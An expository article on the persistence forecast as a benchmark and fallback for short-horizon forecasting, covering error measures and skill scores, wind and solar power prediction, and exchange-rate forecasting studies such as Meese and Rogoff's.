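# The persistence forecast as a benchmark for short-horizon forecasting, and when to fall back to it

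## The persistence forecast and the idea of falling back to it

A persistence forecast predicts that a quantity will equal its last observed value. If a wind farm produces 40 megawatts now, the persistence forecast is 40 megawatts for an hour from now and for six hours from now. Economists and statisticians often call it the no-change forecast or the naive forecast. Forecasters use it mainly as a benchmark, comparing its errors with those of a more elaborate method. Some also use it as a fallback, replacing their own method with it for a while when that method has recently done worse.

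The horizon of a forecast, $h$, is how many time steps ahead it is made. If $y_t$ is the value observed in period $t$, the persistence forecast is $\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t$, the same number for every $h$. Seasonal persistence uses the value from the same point in the previous day, week or year. With a weekly cycle, for example, the forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's value. This suits series with a strong cycle, which plain persistence follows $h$ steps late.

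### Errors and skill, worked by hand

A forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast. The mean absolute error averages the absolute values of the errors, and the mean squared error averages their squares. The loss is the penalty for a single error, in these cases its absolute value or its square. The loss differential is the method's loss minus the benchmark's loss in the same period, so it is positive when the benchmark did better. The table below uses an invented series that stood at 50 just before period 1, with forecasts made one period ahead and absolute error as the loss.

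| Period | Observed | Persistence forecast | Persistence error | Method's forecast | Method's error | Loss differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 | 2 | 51 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 51 | 52 | −1 | 51 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 56 | 51 | 5 | 53 | 3 | −2 |
| 4 | 57 | 56 | 1 | 54 | 3 | +2 |
| 5 | 56 | 57 | −1 | 55 | 1 | 0 |

The mean absolute error of persistence is (2 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 2.0, and the method's is (1 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 5 = 1.6. The mean squared error is 32 / 5 = 6.4 for persistence and 20 / 5 = 4.0 for the method. Squaring gives large misses more weight. The jump in period 3 accounts for half of persistence's total absolute error but 25 of the 32 in its total squared error.

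The skill score turns such a pair of numbers into one:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{method's error}}{\text{benchmark's error}}$$

Here the skill score is 1 − 1.6/2.0 = 0.20 under absolute error and 1 − 4.0/6.4 = 0.375 under squared error. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the benchmark scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather scientists, says meteorologists usually use either persistence or the long-run average as the benchmark. It also warns that the score is unstable in small samples. In the table, for example, leaving out period 3 lowers the skill score to zero under absolute error and to −0.57 under squared error.

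The best forecast also depends on the choice of loss. It is the mean of the possible outcomes under squared error and the median under absolute error. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, gives the example of a product whose daily sales follow a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with a mean of 0.6. The median is zero, so always forecasting zero sales gives the lowest expected absolute error.

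### Why persistence is hard to beat

A random walk is a series whose changes cannot be predicted from its past. Each new value is the previous one plus a random shock $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, uncorrelated with the other shocks. Let $f$ be any forecast made at time $t$. Then:

$$y_{t+h} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} + \varepsilon_{t+2} + \dots + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

$$E\big[(y_{t+h} - f)^2\big] = (y_t - f)^2 + h\sigma^2$$

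$$f = y_t \;\Rightarrow\; E\big[(y_{t+h} - f)^2\big] = h\sigma^2$$

The second line holds because the shocks average zero, which removes the cross term, and are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Only its first part depends on the forecast, and that part is zero when the forecast is the last observed value. The remaining term, $h\sigma^2$, is proportional to the horizon, so the typical error grows with the square root of $h$ and is twice as large four steps ahead as one step ahead. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) uses the same derivation to put an uncertainty range around its persistence baseline. For series that drift back towards a mean, as wind speed does over days, the error follows a different formula.

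On a true random walk, any method that appears to beat persistence does so by luck. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022), many real series come close to this condition, including stock prices, wind power and wind speed, and gains over persistence on such series are often a few percent at most. *4Cast Lab* (2026) presents an open-source application for statistical analysis and tests it on simulated data. One simulation pairs a random walk with slow-moving predictors that have no connection to it, so any win over persistence that the application reports there is false.

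Persistence also became the standard benchmark for practical reasons. It takes almost no computation, and it has no parameters to estimate badly or overfit. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) compared persistence with five linear regressions that forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, from September 2021 to July 2025. The regressions used the current close and eight other indicators, such as market volatility and the unemployment rate. All five had larger errors than persistence, and Sitaula and Opitz suggest that noise in the fitted coefficients outweighed whatever the indicators contributed.

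Persistence also adapts to a new level after one period. In the invented series the level jumps by five in period 3, and both forecasts miss it. One period later persistence is off by 1, while the method, which adjusts gradually, is still off by 3. This quick adjustment does harm when the jump is a temporary spike, because persistence then errs twice, once when the spike arrives and again when it ends. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook, notes that one can call this property high adaptivity or high variance, depending on the setting.

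In a 1984 study described in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012), Schnaars forecast 98 series of annual consumer product sales up to five years ahead, and persistence was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods.

On a strongly seasonal series, plain persistence is an easier benchmark to beat than seasonal persistence. *IND-Eval* (2026), a test suite for forecasting models on industrial data, scales errors so that seasonal persistence scores 1. Plain persistence scores 1.217 on the absolute-error measure across the suite's nine data sources, even though the two forecasts are identical in five of them, which have no seasonal cycle.

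### How leaving persistence out misleads

When a one-step persistence forecast of a stock index is updated every day and plotted against the index, the two lines nearly coincide, because the forecast is the index shifted one day to the right. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that the forecast looks so good because the eye takes in the short horizontal gap between the lines, while the error is the vertical gap on a given day. Readers therefore learn very little from seeing a neural network's predictions closely follow the index, since repeating yesterday's value produces the same picture. If the persistence forecast is instead made once and extended over many days without updates, it is a flat line, which looks like a fault in the model even where it is the best forecast available.

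Correlation has the same weakness. If the level of a series has variance $V$ over the test period, the correlation between each value and the next is approximately

$$R \approx 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared change}}{2V}$$

and it approaches 1 whenever daily changes are small beside the range over which the series wanders. In the S&P 500 test the root mean squared error of persistence (the square root of the mean squared error, which is in index points) was 53.16, and its correlation with the actual closes was 0.9973. By the formula, those two numbers correspond to a level that varied with a standard deviation of about 720 points. The regressions all reached 0.9971, which would sound like near-perfect foresight in a paper that omitted the benchmark. Correlation also ignores any constant bias, so a forecast that is 200 points too high every day could score just as well.

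Sitaula and Opitz then tried 24 designs of recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes sequences step by step, and trained each design 30 times from different random starting points. The best design had an average root mean squared error of 53.97, so none of the 24 matched persistence on average. Single runs sometimes did. The best of 180 runs of the simplest networks reached 52.99, and a paper that reported only that run would show a success. Sitaula and Opitz also found that some published work smooths the actual prices before measuring errors against them. They estimate that smoothing, picking the best run and omitting persistence can together make a model with an actual error of about 55 points look like one with an error of about 34.

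### The scaled error

One remedy is to build persistence into the error measure. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error for this purpose. Suppose a forecaster fits a method on observations $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and tests it on later ones. Then

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{mean absolute error on the test data}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

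The denominator is the mean absolute error of the one-step persistence forecast on the fitting data. Because the numerator and denominator have the same units, the ratio can be compared across series of very different scales.

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the scaled error because existing measures break down on ordinary data. Percentage errors divide by the observed value, so they become infinite when it is zero, as happens in two of their examples, monthly returns on Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant. Dividing each error by persistence's error in the same period fails whenever two consecutive values are equal. The scaled error instead divides by persistence's average absolute error over the whole fitting period, which is zero only if all the values in that period are equal.

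A good method can score above 1, because the denominator always refers to one-step forecasts while the numerator often covers longer horizons. On a random walk with normally distributed shocks, the average error grows with the square root of the horizon, so the best possible forecast four steps ahead scores 2 on average. *Error measures* cites a study in which competitive methods scored 1.38 on monthly data, 1.43 on quarterly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

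A score below 1 also doesn't show that a method beat persistence over the test period. Suppose persistence had a mean absolute error of 2.5 on the data before the invented table began. The method's score is then 1.6 / 2.5 = 0.64, but persistence itself scores 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.80 because the test period was calmer. A rival method scoring 0.90 would be below 1 but would have done worse than persistence. When deciding whether to fall back, it is more useful to compare the method's error with that of persistence over the same periods.

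### The simplest fallback rule

A fallback rule replaces a method's forecast with the benchmark's when a stated condition holds. The simplest one looks at the last $m$ periods, the trailing window: if persistence had the smaller average error over the window, use persistence for the next period, and otherwise use the method. With $d_t$ for the loss differential in period $t$, the rule switches to persistence when

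$$\bar{d}_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} d_{t-i} > 0$$

Anyone who has kept the observed values can compute this, because past persistence forecasts are past observations. The answer depends on $m$. At the end of period 5 in the table, a window of two periods gives an average of +1, so the rule chooses persistence for period 6. Windows of three and five periods give exactly 0 and −0.4, so the method stays in use. The margin also depends on the loss. With a window of four periods, the average favours the method under both losses, but by more under squared error (−2.25) than under absolute error (−0.25).

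The rule for falling back to persistence responds more slowly at longer horizons. The error of a twelve-month forecast can be measured only a year after the forecast is made. By then, the method may have changed, or the conditions that made it fail may have passed.

The effect of the rule has an exact expression. In every period where the rule switches, the forecaster incurs persistence's loss instead of the method's, and saves the difference. The total saving compared with always using the method is therefore

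$$\sum_{t:\ \bar{d}_t > 0} d_{t+1}$$

The gain from the fallback rule is the sum of the loss differentials in the periods immediately after a positive trailing average. The rule helps if those differentials are positive on average, before accounting for any drawbacks of switching. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether recent relative error predicts next period's relative error.

A method's recent record against persistence may sometimes indicate how it will do in the next period. After a lasting jump in level, a method fitted to older data can keep missing in the same direction for many periods, and a short window will detect this early enough for falling back to persistence to help. But a method's average advantage over persistence can also be positive because of one large shock that happened to favor the method, and then it carries no information about the next period. *Low-hanging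 fruit* gives some reason for doubt. It reports that, when forecasts are combined, weights based on past accuracy often do worse than a plain average, and one explanation is that estimating the weights adds noise.

Sitaula and Opitz averaged ten networks' forecasts for the S&P 500 and compared them with persistence over 966 trading days. They used the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether an average loss differential is further from zero than chance would produce. Persistence had the smaller squared error, but if the two forecasts were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 18% of such samples. Almost four years of daily errors were not enough to show which forecast is better overall, so the sign of a ten-day average loss differential is mostly luck, unless the method's accuracy relative to persistence rises and falls over periods much longer than ten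 days.

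## Wind and solar power over the next few hours

Wind farm operators have used persistence as a working forecast as well as a benchmark. According to *Evaluation of simple wind power forecasting methods* (Früh, 2012), many still assumed that the wind would be the same four hours later, at a time when the main contracting in Britain's electricity market took place four hours ahead. The usual alternative is numerical weather prediction, a computer simulation of the atmosphere that starts from measurements of its current state. For the first few hours, these simulations are often less accurate than a forecast that repeats a single reading from the farm's own meter.

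### Why the latest reading is hard to beat

The flow of air over a site usually changes little within an hour or two. A late-1990s paper by Nielsen, Joensen and three colleagues, reprinted in Joensen's *Short-Term Wind Power Prediction* (2002), gives a rough time scale for these changes of $1/f$, where $f$, the Coriolis parameter, measures how strongly the Earth's rotation deflects moving air. With $f$ at about $10^{-4}$ per second, $1/f$ is about 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours.

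Weather models are at a disadvantage over the next few hours because they start from old data. Giebel, Sørensen and Holttinen (2007), in *Forecast error of aggregated wind power*, explain that a weather centre often waits up to two hours for observations to arrive, and the model then takes about two more hours to run. The observations behind the newest forecast can therefore be about four hours old, and they have gaps, for example over the oceans. The model can also take up to six hours to reach a consistent state after taking in new data. By contrast, a persistence forecast uses a meter reading that may be only minutes old.

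Converting wind speed to power adds more error. Früh used a generic turbine that starts at a wind speed of 4 metres per second and reaches full power at 12. Between those speeds, its output rises by an average of an eighth of capacity per metre per second, so a wind forecast error of 1 metre per second becomes a power error of about 12% of capacity. Above 12 metres per second, the same error has no effect on output until the turbine shuts down at 25. A persistence forecast based on the power meter's last reading needs no conversion. Tawn and Browell (2022), in *A review of very short-term wind and solar power forecasting*, judge that over minutes to a few hours the conversion adds more uncertainty than the natural variability of the weather. If so, even a good wind forecast can produce a worse power forecast than persistence does.

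### Errors for a series that returns to its mean

On a random walk the error of persistence grows without limit. A wind farm's output can't do that, because it stays between zero and the farm's capacity and keeps returning towards an average. Suppose the series has a constant mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that values $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho$. The persistence error is the difference between two such values, so its expected square is

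$$E\big[(y_{t+k} - y_t)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

A forecast that always predicts the long-run mean, which meteorologists call climatology, has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$ at every horizon. Persistence has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is lower only when $\rho$ exceeds 0.5.

A blend puts weight $a$ on the last value and $1-a$ on the mean. Its error is $(y_{t+k}-\mu) - a(y_t-\mu)$, and the expected square is

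$$\sigma^2(1 + a^2 - 2a\rho) = \sigma^2\big[(1-\rho^2) + (a-\rho)^2\big]$$

The second term is zero when $a = \rho$, so the best blend is $\rho y_t + (1-\rho)\mu$, with an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. Setting $a=1$ gives the persistence forecast, and $a=0$ gives the mean.

When $\rho$ is 0.9, persistence has a squared error of $0.20\sigma^2$ and the blend $0.19\sigma^2$, so blending reduces the error by only 5%. When $\rho$ is 0.5, persistence and the mean both have an error of $\sigma^2$ and the blend has $0.75\sigma^2$. When $\rho$ is 0, the last value carries no information and the blend is the mean. Persistence then has an error of $2\sigma^2$, because the last value and the value being forecast both vary randomly about the mean, and their variances add.

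To turn this into hours, suppose the correlation between values one hour apart is 0.9 and that it shrinks by the same factor with each further hour. The squared errors, in units of $\sigma^2$, are then:

| Hours ahead | Correlation | Persistence | Mean | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.77 |
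| 12 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.92 |

Persistence is more accurate than the mean up to six hours ahead and less accurate from the seventh hour on. A blend of the two is more accurate than either throughout, and its advantage over the better of them is largest around the horizon where they are equally accurate.

Real correlations fall less steadily. At Hollandsbjerg, a Danish wind farm, Nielsen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between consecutive half-hourly averages in both summer and winter. If the correlation kept shrinking by that factor every half hour, persistence would beat the mean for ten and a half hours. But the summer correlation also rose and fell with the daily cycle of the wind, so the constant rate held only at short horizons. Over a year of data, the blend of persistence and the mean was almost identical to persistence for the first three hours, had clearly smaller errors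 than either after that, and came close to the mean beyond about 24 hours.

### The blend as the benchmark

Meteorologists generally agree that a skill score should use the most accurate naive forecast as its benchmark. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, pointed out that the best blend of persistence and the mean is more accurate than either, so neither should be the benchmark. By then, meteorologists had known about the blend's greater accuracy for about thirty years, but it had hardly affected how they scored forecasts. Murphy expected many published skill scores to fall if the blend became the benchmark. In the table above, a method with a squared error of $0.6\sigma^2$ six hours ahead has a skill score of 0.40 against the mean, 0.36 against persistence and only 0.16 against the blend.

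Nielsen and colleagues made the same proposal for wind power, arguing that the blend should replace persistence as the benchmark for any horizon beyond about three hours. Madsen, Pinson and colleagues then wrote a protocol for comparing forecasting systems in the European research project Anemos, *Standardizing the performance evaluation of short-term wind prediction models* (2005). It describes several reference models, including the blend, and the project applied it to more than ten systems. Dazhi Yang later recommended the blend for day-ahead solar forecasts in *Standard of reference* (2019), using data from 32 sites around the world, and *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* recommends it for solar skill scores generally.

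The main objection to the blend is that it requires estimating a mean and a correlation for every horizon. Persistence needs only one reading, so it works on a farm's first day of operation. Nielsen and colleagues advise against borrowing correlations from another site, because correlations depend on the location and the time of year. Evaluators who use different years of data, or treat the seasons differently, will also get different benchmarks and slightly different skill scores for the same forecast.

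A wrong weight adds $(a-\rho)^2\sigma^2$ to the squared error, so with the right mean the blend still beats persistence whenever $a$ lies between $2\rho-1$ and 1. At a correlation of 0.9 that means any weight between 0.8 and 1, and at 0.5 any weight between 0 and 1. Over the first hour or two, the blend therefore gains little over persistence, and a poor estimate of the weight can easily erase that gain. Around the crossover, almost any reasonable weight improves on persistence.

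Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence*, forecast solar output in quarter-hour steps up to four hours ahead for eight Australian plants and ten Belgian provinces. They blended a solar version of persistence with recent average conditions, using weights fitted to data from June 2026. In three later test periods between July and November, the blend's root mean squared error was 5 to 8% lower than that of persistence alone. Its mean absolute error was lower in two of the periods, but in September and October it was higher, at 7.86% of capacity against 7.62% for persistence. They attributed this to the weights being chosen for squared error, which made them less suited to absolute error.

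A second objection is that a blend may be less useful to the people who rely on the forecast, because it pulls every forecast towards the average. At a correlation of 0.5, its forecasts vary only half as much as the actual output. Giebel and colleagues observe that more advanced time-series methods also pull forecasts towards the average, which improves their scores without always helping the client, and that these methods beat persistence by only about 10%. A grid operator who worries about sudden drops in power gets little warning from a forecast that stays near the average.

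Many evaluators still use persistence. The Solar Forecast Arbiter, a public evaluation service, offers persistence and several weather models as built-in benchmarks. EPRI's *Benchmark Forecasts*, the guide to these options, lists ease of implementation among the criteria for choosing a benchmark and leaves the final choice to the user.

### Clear-sky persistence for solar power

Solar output has a large component that nobody needs to forecast. Astronomers can compute the Sun's path for any place and date, and from it solar forecasters estimate the output a plant would have under a cloudless sky. Dividing the actual output $y_t$ by this clear-sky output $C_t$ gives the clear-sky index. Clear-sky persistence, which many solar papers call smart persistence, assumes that the index stays the same:

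$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \frac{y_t}{C_t}\, C_{t+h}$$

Suppose a plant's clear-sky output is 20 megawatts at 8:00 and 40 megawatts at 10:00, and thin cloud reduces its actual output at 8:00 to 15. The clear-sky index is 15/20, or 0.75, so the clear-sky forecast for 10:00 is 30 megawatts, while the plain persistence forecast is 15.

If the plant produces 32 megawatts at 10:00, plain persistence is wrong by 17 and clear-sky persistence by 2. A rival method that forecasts 29 is wrong by 3. Its skill score under absolute error is 0.82 against plain persistence and −0.5 against clear-sky persistence. The first score is high because the method accounts for the Sun's predictable climb in the morning. Solar researchers who compare only with plain persistence therefore make their methods look better than they are.

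The error of clear-sky persistence is the clear-sky output at the target time multiplied by the change in the clear-sky index, so it reflects changes in cloud or in the plant itself but not the Sun's movement. Clear-sky persistence can also improve a larger model. Sun and colleagues built a neural network one component at a time, retraining it at each step, and adding a clear-sky persistence forecast lowered the mean absolute error by 0.45 to 0.58 percentage points of capacity, more than any other component.

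Near sunrise, the clear-sky output is close to zero and the index, which divides by it, becomes unstable, so Sun and colleagues set a minimum for the denominator and cap the ratio in their network. A plant's clear-sky output also depends on the direction its panels face and on its inverters (the equipment that converts panel output to alternating current). Sun and colleagues estimated clear-sky output by fitting a curve near the top of each site's past output, so their version of clear-sky persistence also needs a fitted quantity.

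Früh tried a similar correction for wind, using 46 years of hourly wind speeds from Machrihanish on the west coast of Scotland. He compared plain persistence with a forecast that added the usual change in output between the current hour and the target hour. The daily cycle of wind is weak, and the correction made much less difference than it does for solar power. When Früh worked from output data, the ranking of the two forecasts reversed at a horizon of six hours. When he worked from wind speed and converted to power afterwards, the corrected forecast was better at every horizon. A third forecast extended the trend of the past three hours and was worse than both, which suggests that a recent rise in wind power is a poor predictor of whether the rise will continue.

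Even the better forecasts often missed by more than 10% of the turbine's capacity. About 65% came within that margin one hour ahead, and about 30% did twelve hours ahead.

### Where the crossover lies

How long persistence remains the better forecast depends on what it is compared with. It beats the long-run mean until the correlation between current and future output falls to 0.5. Giebel and colleagues reported in 2007 that weather models overtook time-series methods after four to six hours, and in some cases after two. The dividing line in common use has changed little since then. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) assigns the first six hours to time-series methods and everything later to methods that use weather models.

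*Local wind speed forecasting at short time horizons* (Baggio, Pujol and colleagues, 2025) compares persistence at 278 weather stations in south-eastern France with AROME, the French weather service's high-resolution model, and with a neural network that uses recent station readings and forecasts from AROME and a second weather model. The network's root mean squared error was 6.2% lower than that of persistence one hour ahead and 45% lower six hours ahead. Compared with AROME, it was 37% lower at one hour and 28% lower at six. These figures imply that persistence had about a third less error than AROME at one hour and about 31% more at six.

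Baggio and colleagues expected AROME's error to change little over these horizons. If it was constant, and the squared error of persistence grew evenly between them, persistence's error would overtake AROME's a little after three hours. But the dataset contained only AROME's midnight run, so a forecast made at 18:00 used a simulation started 18 hours earlier. With more recent runs, the crossover would probably come sooner. The comparison is also for wind speed, so it excludes any error from converting AROME's forecasts to power.

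For solar power, Sun and colleagues compared clear-sky persistence with a generic conversion of weather forecasts into output. Averaged over the four hours, the mean absolute error of persistence was 28% to 46% lower than the conversion's across the three periods. The conversion was crude: it assumed a single panel orientation for every site, had no fitted coefficients, and overestimated Belgian output by about 9% of capacity. A model calibrated to each plant would do better, so the gap reflects the weakness of an uncorrected weather forecast more than the strength of persistence.

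Persistence is much less competitive with methods that combine recent measurements with weather forecasts. Sun and colleagues' neural network had a mean absolute error about a third lower than clear-sky persistence in each period, and their simpler tree-based models did almost as well. The method in *Fourier Geometric Wind Power Forecasting with Numerical Weather Prediction* (2026) used both kinds of input and had lower average error on three wind farms than methods using weather forecasts alone, with larger gains at longer horizons. Weather forecasts may not improve accuracy over the first hour. Tawn and Browell describe a study in which adding weather-model inputs did not improve neural networks that forecast solar output up to an hour ahead from the plant's own measurements.

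Sky cameras are a newer alternative to persistence for forecasts minutes ahead, because they can photograph a cloud before it reaches the panels. *SolarBench* (Nie, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested image-based models at 11 sites on five continents, from 10 minutes to two hours ahead. The models had a median skill score of roughly 10 to 20% against clear-sky persistence. Persistence remained highly competitive under steady skies and was often better at catching ramps (rapid rises and falls). The image-based models often captured fewer than 5% of ramps, because models trained to reduce average error produce smooth forecasts. Nie and colleagues say persistence caught more ramps by repeating recent swings, without predicting them.

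Persistence can still be the more accurate forecast at the shortest horizons. In *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (2026), a model that generates future sky images along with the solar forecast did worse than clear-sky persistence at its shortest horizon, and its overall advantage came from the middle and later ones. Tawn and Browell cite an older method that tracked cloud shadows with cameras and was less accurate than persistence 25 minutes ahead.

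Faster weather forecasts should start to beat persistence at shorter horizons. *SolarSeer* (2025) introduced a learned model that had smaller errors than HRRR, a high-resolution American weather model, at horizons from 1 to 24 hours across the United States. Learned models like this can remove most of the computing time, but the wait for observations remains, so even an instant model would start from atmospheric data up to two hours old.

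### Falling back by horizon

Evidence of this kind supports a fallback rule that does not depend on recent errors. The forecaster picks a crossover horizon $h^*$ in advance, then uses persistence up to $h^*$ and the weather model beyond it. The Solar Forecast Arbiter divides its benchmarks similarly, using persistence for 5, 15 and 60 minutes ahead and weather models for the rest of the day, though it also issues a persistence forecast one day ahead.

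Choosing by horizon avoids the main weakness of a short trailing window. The forecaster can average the loss differential at each horizon over months or years of forecasts, so one lucky week hardly matters. The pattern should also continue for physical reasons, since weather models will still be delayed and the air will still change slowly next month. The best $h^*$ does depend on the age of the weather forecast. If new runs arrive every six hours, a three-hour forecast made just before an arrival uses a run nearly six hours older than the run available to a forecast made just after, so the best $h^*$ is later just before an arrival.

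A hard change at $h^*$ wastes information, though. At the crossover the two forecasts are equally accurate, and both know something useful. Let each have an expected squared error of $s^2$, and let $c$ be the correlation between their errors. The simple average of the two forecasts then has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{s^2(1+c)}{2}$$

which is below $s^2$ unless the two make identical errors. For persistence and the long-run mean at $\rho = 0.5$, the correlation between errors is 0.5 and the formula gives $0.75\sigma^2$, as before. For persistence and a weather model, $c$ may well be lower, because persistence misses changes in the weather while the weather model tends to miss local conditions. With $c = 0.3$, averaging would cut the squared error by 35%.

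Away from the crossover the best weights are unequal, but they seldom go all the way to 1 and 0. If the better forecast has root mean squared error $s_1$ and the other $s_2$, the best weight on the better one is

$$w = \frac{s_2^2 - c\,s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2c\,s_1 s_2}$$

This stays below 1 if $c$ is less than $s_1/s_2$. In the French data that ratio was about 0.67 one hour ahead, so unless the errors of persistence and AROME had a higher correlation than that, it was worth giving AROME some weight even where it was much less accurate than persistence. The neural network's 6.2% advantage over persistence at that horizon is consistent with this, though the network also corrected local biases and used data from neighbouring stations.

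An abrupt switch from persistence to the weather model also produces an odd forecast. Suppose the farm is producing 40 megawatts and the weather model gives 70 for the next several hours. With $h^*$ at four hours, the forecast stays at 40 through the fourth hour and jumps to 70 in the fifth, a ramp that neither forecast contains. If the weights shift gradually from persistence to the weather model, the forecast rises over several hours.

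When forecasts are combined, their weights have to suit the horizon. Sun and colleagues gave their network a second path that relied mainly on weather forecasts and averaged the two paths equally. The mean absolute error rose by 0.17 to 0.39 percentage points of capacity, although the increase in one period could have been due to chance. They then replaced the equal weights with a learned gate, which set the weights using the horizon, the age of the last meter reading, recent forecast errors and other inputs. The gate lowered the error by 0.16 to 0.18 points, which did not fully reverse the increase. The first path already contained weather information, and with normal meter data the finished network was no better than that path alone. When Sun and colleagues hid the latest 24 hours of meter readings, the finished network did better than the first path in two of the three periods. A persistence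 forecast needs a recent reading, so the weather forecast becomes the fallback when there isn't one.

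## Exchange rates and index futures

Persistence suits wind power because the air over a site changes slowly. It is also hard to beat in financial markets, where prices can move sharply within minutes, because traders act on price changes they can predict. If they could tell that a currency would rise 1% in the next hour, they would buy it now and push the price up until the remaining gain no longer covered the cost of trading. After that, only unexpected news moves the price. Changes over short periods should therefore be nearly unpredictable, and the price should be close to a random walk.

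The argument allows small predictable changes. Nobody profits from a change smaller than the cost of trading on it, and shares tend to rise slowly because investors want a return for bearing risk. Over minutes or days, both effects are tiny compared with the unexpected changes.

An exchange rate that moves almost like a random walk can still reflect the state of the economy. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, points out that an efficient market sets an exchange rate at its best guess of the two currencies' relative value, so the rate should depend on economic conditions. Sarno and Valente (2005), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, credit Engel and West with reconciling this dependence with near-random movement in 2005. If economic conditions wander without returning to an average, and traders give the distant future almost as much weight as the present, then an exchange rate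 that depends entirely on those conditions will behave almost like a random walk.

### Meese and Rogoff's test

In the 1970s economists developed several models of exchange rates that fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested whether three of them could forecast. All three are versions of one equation:

$$s = a_0 + a_1(m-m^*) + a_2(q-q^*) + a_3(r-r^*) + a_4(\pi-\pi^*) + a_5 B + a_6 B^* + u$$

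Here $s$ is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, $m$ the logarithm of the money supply, $q$ the logarithm of real income, $r$ the short-term interest rate, $\pi$ expected long-run inflation, $B$ the cumulated trade balance and $u$ an error. Stars mark the foreign country's values. In theory $a_1$ is 1, so doubling the supply of dollars doubles the dollar price of marks. The flexible-price monetary model omits the inflation and trade terms, the sticky-price monetary model omits only the trade terms, and the Hooper–Morton model includes every term.

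Meese and Rogoff forecast the dollar's exchange rate against the mark, the yen, the pound and a trade-weighted group of currencies, at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months. Their data began in March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, and their forecasts ran from November 1976 to June 1981. They re-estimated each model every month as new data arrived. They gave the models the actual future money supplies and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

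Even so, none of the three models had a lower root mean squared error than persistence at any horizon in the main results. An autoregression, which forecasts the rate from its own past, and a vector autoregression, which also uses past values of the economic variables, did not beat persistence either. The table below comes from a variant in which price levels replaced money supplies, because the link between money and prices had become unstable. Errors are approximately in percent.

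| Dollar against | Months ahead | Persistence | Best of the three models | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 20.55 | 21.80 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.48 |
| Trade-weighted | 12 | 8.65 | 9.45 | 10.48 |

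Persistence was the best forecast available, but it still missed the yen by about 18% a year ahead. If the yen had followed a random walk, the error would have grown with the square root of the horizon, reaching 12.8% at twelve months. The larger actual error means that the yen's monthly changes tended to run in the same direction during those years. The earlier data did not reveal this trend, and a forecast that extended the average past change did much worse than persistence for the yen.

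Some variants did beat persistence. With a different measure of expected inflation, the Hooper–Morton model was 2% better for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months. Blends of two forecasts sometimes beat persistence one month ahead, but no pair did so for more than one exchange rate. With so many variants, a few would win even if none of the models had any skill. The twelve-month results also come from less than five years of forecasts, so they cover only a few non-overlapping years.

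In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff tested whether the models had failed because eight years of data were too few to estimate their coefficients. Instead of estimating the coefficients, they took a wide range of values from economic theory and earlier research. The models still failed to beat persistence at horizons under twelve months, although persistence's advantage shrank as the horizon approached a year.

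The forward rate, a price agreed today for exchanging currencies at a later date, also failed to beat persistence, except for the mark at twelve months. It differs from the current rate by the gap between the two countries' interest rates. If dollar deposits pay four percentage points a year more than mark deposits, the forward price of the mark is about 0.33% higher one month ahead. Even if that were exactly the rise to expect, forecasting it would lower the one-month error only from 3.17% to about 3.15%. An improvement of half a percent is hard to detect in a few years of monthly data.

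### Later attempts to forecast currencies

When Rossi reviewed the literature and ran new tests thirty years later, her answer to whether exchange rates are predictable was "It depends". Models based on relative prices or money supplies usually had no success at horizons under two to three years. The more promising predictors were countries' net foreign assets and the variables in the Taylor rule, a formula that links a central bank's interest rate to inflation and output. Simple linear models with few coefficients did best. Persistence remained the hardest benchmark to beat. No predictor beat it across all countries and periods, and the successes were occasional and short-lived. Rossi notes that the Federal Reserve's staff typically assume a constant dollar in their baseline forecasts.

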